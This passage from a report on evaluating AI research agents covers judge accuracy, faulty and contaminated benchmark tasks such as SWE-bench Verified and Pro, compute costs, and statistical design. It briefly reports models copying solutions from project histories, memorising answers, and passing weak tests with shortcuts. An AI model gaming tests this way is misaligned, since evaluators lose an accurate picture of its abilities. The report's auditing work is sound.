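| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 30 of 39 (77%) |
| o3 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 82.3 | 24 of 39 (62%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1 | 87.0 | 19 of 39 (49%) |

A program that always answered "criteria met" would have matched 20 verdicts, one more than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 clearly did better, at 77%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 87%. It led o3 by only four claims. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and we found no scores for newer ones.

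Neither of the judge's scores predicted the verdicts well. GPT-5 and o3 were almost equal on execution, and GPT-5-mini scored 87 for interpretation despite getting half of the verdicts wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also counted inconclusive answers as incorrect. An agent that reports that it couldn't run the code is much less harmful than one that confirms a false claim, so a benchmark should count the two separately.

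Translating the code into Python often helped the agents get it to run, because they didn't have to install other languages and their libraries. But a faulty translation can run without errors and give different numbers, which lead to a wrong verdict. In a separate test, when GPT-5 had to write the analysis code itself, its verdicts agreed with the human teams' less often.

The models were weakest at finding new data. For the 19 studies with data on the web, GPT-5 found at least one of the necessary sources for 12 but all of them for only 3. The benchmark supplied the correct data for the later stages, so it could still test the analysis of an agent that had failed the search. The search score may be too strict because it counts only the sources that the human teams used, so an agent that found a different but suitable dataset would get no credit.

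A claim that fails to replicate may still be true. If an effect is real and each new study has an 80% chance of detecting it, about one study in five will miss it. The human verdicts therefore show whether the new data met the criteria, and an agent that matches them has judged those data correctly. Deciding whether the original claim is true would take more studies.

### When the tests are wrong

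The best evidence on how often execution tests are faulty comes from software engineering. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are based on real bug reports, and most of their tests come from the code change that fixed the bug. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in many of the 500.

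OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. They concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written:

| Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require a specific implementation that the description doesn't ask for | 49 |
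| The tests check for additional functions that the description doesn't mention | 26 |
| Other problems | 7 |

In one task, the agent has to make a program read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the tests check all three bugs that the original change fixed, but the description covers only one.

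The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. If all the other tasks were sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, so the true share is probably at least that high. Reference runs would not have exposed these faults, because the programmers' own fix has the expected function name and repairs all three bugs.

Nearly impossible tasks can, however, help to detect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. The system that scored 97% by September 2026 failed only 15 tasks, so if the tasks and tests were still the same, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Memory is a more plausible explanation for most of these results than good guessing, though guessing could explain some.

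In February 2026, OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation later that year. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of those tasks are broken too.

For this audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. Agents then ran tests and read the surrounding code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews weren't fully independent, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinion. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so both may have missed some faults.

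Some tests were too weak rather than too strict, and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

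OpenAI carried out both audits itself, although it sells models that compete on these benchmarks. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, because contamination can make rival models look better. The choice of tasks could also favour OpenAI, since the first audit examined only tasks that its own model struggled with. However, OpenAI published specific examples that anyone can check, and it withdrew its own recommendation within months. The faults are probably real, but an independent audit would give a more trustworthy estimate of how common they are.

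Failures by strong agents deserve the closest inspection because a larger share of them come from faulty tasks. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every correct solution. An agent that solves 20% of the sound tasks fails 82 tasks, and the faulty ones account for 12% of those failures. An agent that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails 19, and the faulty ones account for 53%.

Reviewing only the failures biases the corrected scores upward, though, because regrading a failure can raise a score but never lower it. Designers should also check a random sample of the passes for shortcuts and incomplete solutions that the tests accepted.

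## Paying for the runs

Reference runs, repeated attempts and audits make a benchmark more trustworthy but also more expensive. Testing a research agent has three costs: the language model's *tokens* (the word fragments it reads and writes, which providers charge for), the computers that run the experiments, and the grading. Published cost figures often cover only the tokens.

### What the published figures leave out

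In the 2025 PaperBench paper, Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt by o1 to reproduce a paper used $400 of tokens, and that grading it with o3-mini cost another $66. At those rates, one attempt at each of the 20 papers would cost about $9,300, and the three attempts per paper they ran would cost nearly $28,000. These totals exclude the graphics processor used for each attempt and the OpenAI credit, up to $1,000, that agents could spend in their experiments.

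The cost of grading depends heavily on which model is the judge. Grading one paper with o1 cost $830, and o1's F1 score against human grades was 0.84, compared with 0.83 for o3-mini. GPT-4o-mini cost only $8 but scored 0.59, not far above the 0.49 for random guessing.

*MLR-Bench* lists average costs of $1.15 per finished paper for o4-mini, $1.24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and $2.40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is unclear from the accompanying text whether these figures cover Claude Code's tokens for the experiments, the four-GPU server or the two judges. They probably leave out something important, because at those prices all three models could have written papers on all 201 topics for less than $1,000 in total, yet the developers ran only ten topics "to keep the experiments manageable". The limit was presumably machine time or people's time.

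Kon and colleagues state that their costs for EXP-Bench cover only the tokens of the agent's main model, and exclude computing and any other models the agent called. Each attempt could occupy four A40 graphics processors for 40 minutes, so one agent's 461 attempts could take up to 1,229 GPU-hours. On token costs, o3-mini offered the best value and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the slowest, so adding hardware costs would widen the gap, because it would occupy the graphics processors for longer.

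### The speedrun's missing factor of ten

For the speedrun benchmark, Zhao and colleagues combined 19 tasks with six hint settings, five search methods and four models, and repeated each combination three times:

$$19\times 6\times 5\times 4\times 3=6{,}840\ \text{runs}$$

Runs averaged about ten hours on a machine with eight H100s, or 80 GPU-hours each. The total for all 6,840 runs is therefore about 547,200 GPU-hours, or almost eight years on one such machine. But the version of the paper dated September 3, 2025 gives the total as 6,840 × 8 H100 hours, which is 54,720, a tenth of that.

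Zhao and colleagues probably forgot to multiply by ten. The lower total would be correct if the agents' scripts ran for just one hour per search and the other nine hours went to something else, such as waiting for the model. But the paper gives the ten-hour average right after a maximum of 20 hours, which is the time limit for 20 scripts of an hour each, so both figures seem to refer to time spent running scripts.

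Testing a new agent requires only part of the full experiment. With one hint setting, one search method and three repeats, the 19 tasks take 57 runs, or about 4,560 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $9,100, excluding tokens.

### Budgets compared

The table shows how much time and hardware each attempt gets. The dollar figures come from a comparison by Garikaparthi and colleagues, and a dash means the comparison has no figure for that benchmark.

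| Benchmark | Time limit | Graphics processors | Maximum GPU-hours | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 2 hours | One with 16 GB of memory | 2 | $4 |
| EXP-Bench | 40 minutes | Four A40s | 2.7 | – |
| PaperBench | 12 hours | One A10 | 12 | $466 |
| ResearchGym | 12–24 hours | One with 12 GB of memory | 24 | $10–20 |
| AIRS-Bench | 24 hours | One H200 | 24 | – |
| ResearchFlow-Eval | 72 hours | One with 32 GB of memory | 72 | – |
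| Speedrun | 20 hours | Eight H100s | 160 | – |

The listed costs don't seem to include hardware. PaperBench's $466 is the $400 for tokens plus the $66 for grading. The same comparison lists MLGym, another machine-learning benchmark, at about $1 for half an hour with 640 GB of graphics memory. Eight H100s have that much memory, and renting them for half an hour would cost $8 at the price assumed above.

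The compute needed to test an agent depends as much on the number of attempts as on their length. AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks, each attempted ten times, so testing one agent takes 200 H200s for 24 hours, or 4,800 GPU-hours. Jiang and colleagues allowed three times as long per attempt in ResearchFlow-Eval, but each system made only two attempts at the main task, for a maximum of 144 GPU-hours.

Tests of more general skills are usually much cheaper. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. But testing one agent on eight benchmarks still costs a median of about $800 in model fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

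Agents' costs are also hard to compare when developers count tokens differently. To address this, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the costs of 58,197 attempts from the leaderboard with one standard method.

### Running fewer tasks

Most benchmarks of complete research projects are already small. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists RE-Bench as having 7 tasks, MLGym 13 and PaperBench 20. FIRE-Bench itself has 40, making it one of the largest of its kind. Its developers prepared another 60 papers but haven't tested any agents on them.

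*MLS-Bench* (2026) has 140 machine-learning research tasks, which take 704.7 H100-hours to run. A selection of 30 still covers all 12 research areas and takes 99.2 H100-hours, or 86% less, partly because its tasks are shorter on average. But if scores vary equally in both sets, the random error of the average score is about 2.2 times as large with 30 tasks as with 140.

Developers can also look for a subset of tasks that ranks earlier agents in the same order as the full benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* warns that there is little data for this, since seven of the eight benchmarks it studied had results from only 13 to 38 agents and two scaffolds each. A subset that works for those agents might not work for an agent that solves problems differently.

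*EarlyEval* (2026) keeps all the tasks but predicts the outcome of each attempt before it finishes. On three benchmarks of software engineering and tool use, this greatly reduced steps and tokens while largely preserving success rates and rankings. Early prediction is riskier for research, because an unfinished experiment leaves no result to check, and an agent that would have recovered from a bad start is stopped before it can.

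### Checking before executing

Running only the submissions that pass an initial check also saves compute. In EXP-Bench, the grader ran 1,414 (44%) of the 3,227 submissions from the seven combinations of model and scaffold. The disadvantage is that the execution scores then cover different tasks for different agents.

The grader could skip many more runs without changing the strictest EXP-Bench score. Only 1.4% of o3-mini's submissions had a correct design, implementation and conclusion, so the grader needed to run about six of them instead of 420. Skipping the rest would give up the separate scores for code that runs, but those could be estimated at much lower cost by running a random sample of all the submissions.

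### Stopping sooner

A short time limit makes a benchmark only slightly less accurate if agents stop making progress early. On PaperBench, tripling the limit from 12 to 36 hours raised o1's score from 24.4% to just 26.0%. But a limit that is too short can reverse a ranking. A one-hour test would have ranked o1 above the human researchers, who came out ahead in the two-day test.

Starace and colleagues measured this without a separate run for each time limit. They saved o1's work every hour during the 36-hour run and graded the versions from five of those hours. The only extra cost is grading, and the results show whether a shorter limit would have been enough for that agent, though not whether it would be enough for the next one. Claude Fable 5, for example, kept improving long after its first 24 hours in the NanoGPT speedrun.

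### Grading code without running it

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the judge grades only the code requirements. The agent doesn't need a GPU, and nobody runs the submission. Grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66, and Starace and colleagues expect attempts to take half as long. Together, these savings would cut the total for 20 papers from about $9,300 to $4,200.

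The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was 0.48, which they describe as weak. They give the relationship as

$$\text{full score}=0.45\times\text{Code-Dev score}+0.05$$

The formula gives a full score of 24.5% for o1's Code-Dev average of 43.4%, close to the actual 24.4%. A line fitted to a set of results normally passes through their average, so this match isn't evidence that the formula predicts well. The correlation of 0.48 means that Code-Dev scores account for only 23% of the variation in the full scores (0.48² ≈ 0.23). The formula's typical prediction error is only about 12% smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

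The correlation also comes from a single model, so it doesn't show whether Code-Dev ranks different models correctly. And the judge agreed with people least often on code requirements, the only ones Code-Dev keeps. Code-Dev is a cheap way to check whether a change has broken an agent, but it can't establish that an agent reproduces results.

### Predicting which experiment will succeed

Agents can also use less computing power by choosing their experiments better. In Foster and colleagues' system, the agent writes 15 possible changes to its program at each step. A *research preference model* compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The preference model is a language model without extra training. One version only reads the plans, the code and the results of earlier experiments, while the other can run small pilot experiments before choosing.

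The team tested the preference model on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches. For each pair, the model had to pick the program that led to the better result, either directly or after further changes. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One model, reading only | 65–67% |
| Three models combined, reading only | 69% |
| Pilot experiments, 5 minutes | 78.5% |
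| Pilot experiments, 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| Pilot experiments, 4 hours | 84.0% |

Five minutes of experiments improved accuracy far more than consulting two extra models. Extending the experiments from 30 minutes to four hours added only about one percentage point. The team had removed pairs of programs with nearly equal results, so accuracy would be lower in a real search, but choosing the wrong program from such a pair does little harm.

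On AIRS-Bench, the reading-only version needed 14.9 hours to match the ordinary agent's 24-hour score, and the version with five-minute pilots needed 15.5. After the full 24 hours, they scored 0.711 and 0.729, compared with 0.684 for the ordinary agent. The evidence that the two versions are better is fairly thin, since a run with either one beat an ordinary run on the same task about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals start just above 50%.

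The savings also leave out the cost of running the language model, which Foster and colleagues assume will become negligible. They ran their own copy of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the reading-only version spent 0.66 hours of each 24-hour run on comparisons. Someone who pays a provider per token might save less, since each step requires 15 proposals and 14 comparisons.

A preference model makes research cheaper, but it can't replace the grader. If a benchmark used the reading-only predictions to decide which of two agents did better, it would be wrong about three times in ten. The evaluator can save money only by shortening the runs.

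Many benchmarks use small experiments in place of large ones, and the pilots also provide some evidence on how well this works. Garikaparthi and colleagues, for example, considered only papers whose experiments fit on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. In the pilots, predictions were more accurate when agents used the full training data than when they used part of it. Predictions were no worse when agents trained for less time, but they were worse when agents removed the learning-rate schedule or simplified how the program varies its training data. These are only correlations, because the agents chose their own shortcuts, but they suggest that a small experiment should keep the features that make a method work, even if it shortens everything else.

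### What ten tasks can distinguish

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's papers on MLR-Bench scored 4.70 on average and o4-mini's scored 3.95. The standard deviations across the ten tasks were 1.22 and 0.71. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's lead is therefore

$$0.75\pm 2.14\sqrt{\frac{1.22^2+0.71^2}{10}}=0.75\pm 0.95$$

where 2.14 is the appropriate multiplier for samples this small. Claude could be 1.7 points better than o4-mini or 0.2 points worse. *MLR-Bench* suggests o4-mini as the more economical choice, but these results can't show whether the more expensive papers are any better.

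The developers would need about 30 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.75 points. To detect a lead of 0.20, the gap between o4-mini and Gemini, they would need almost 230, more than the benchmark contains. With ten tasks, they could reliably detect only leads of about 1.3 points or more.

The formula treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but both models worked on the same ten tasks. If some tasks are hard for every model, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task removes that shared difficulty and gives a narrower interval. This requires no extra runs, only the scores for each task, so benchmark results should include those as well as the averages.

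### More tasks or more repeats

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs can spread them over many tasks or repeat a few tasks several times. Let *T* be the number of tasks and *r* the number of attempts at each. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of an agent's average score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Tr}}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ measures how much the agent's true average differs between tasks, and $\sigma_w$ how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose these are 20 and 10 points, and the budget allows 60 runs:

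| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 3 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 6 | 6.5 points |
| 5 | 12 | 9.0 points |

More tasks are always better by this measure, because repeats reduce only the second term. The reason to repeat tasks is that new ones cost money to prepare. If preparing a task costs as much as *k* runs, the best number of attempts is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{k}$$

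With the same spreads, if preparing a task costs as much as 36 runs, the best number of attempts per task is three. But designers prepare each task only once, however many agents they test. With nine agents, the preparation cost per agent equals the cost of four runs, and the best number of attempts falls to one. Designers should therefore pay for more tasks when many people will use the benchmark.

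Under the same assumptions, running AIRS-Bench's 20 tasks ten times each gives a standard error of 4.5 points. Running them twice each would raise it only to 4.7 points and use a fifth of the computing. But real agents may vary more between attempts than these assumptions allow. On a task that involves working out what a pronoun refers to, one GPT-5 agent averaged 69% over ten attempts, but its best attempt reached 91%. Repeats are also necessary to measure reliability, and they matter more when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because the difficulty of the tasks affects both agents and cancels out.

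Agents should also get the same number of attempts if the evaluator compares their best results. *AIRA_2* had only four attempts at the pronoun task, fewer than the GPT-5 agent. Its best accuracy was 91.3%, slightly below the GPT-5 agent's 91.5%, although its average was 22 points higher. The extra attempts gave the less reliable GPT-5 agent more chances of a lucky result.

### Who can afford to check

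High costs mainly exclude university groups, small companies and independent auditors. *EarlyEval* reports that one run of SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks that involve images, cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Developers may need dozens of such runs while they improve an agent. Garikaparthi and colleagues also note that benchmarks requiring eight H100 GPUs are hard for others to reproduce.

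The speedrun study came mainly from Meta, which used its own cluster of H100 graphics processors, while the university-led teams behind EXP-Bench and MLR-Bench used machines with four older or cheaper ones. As a result, companies that build AI models are also best able to run the most demanding tests of them. Access to models can also be an obstacle. OpenAI's team couldn't finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PaperBench because Anthropic limits how fast customers can use its models.

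Publishing complete logs lets more people check the results. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their attempts, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Anyone can search them for cheating, grading errors or miscounted costs without paying for the runs again. Repeating an experiment or testing a new agent still requires the original hardware or something close to it.
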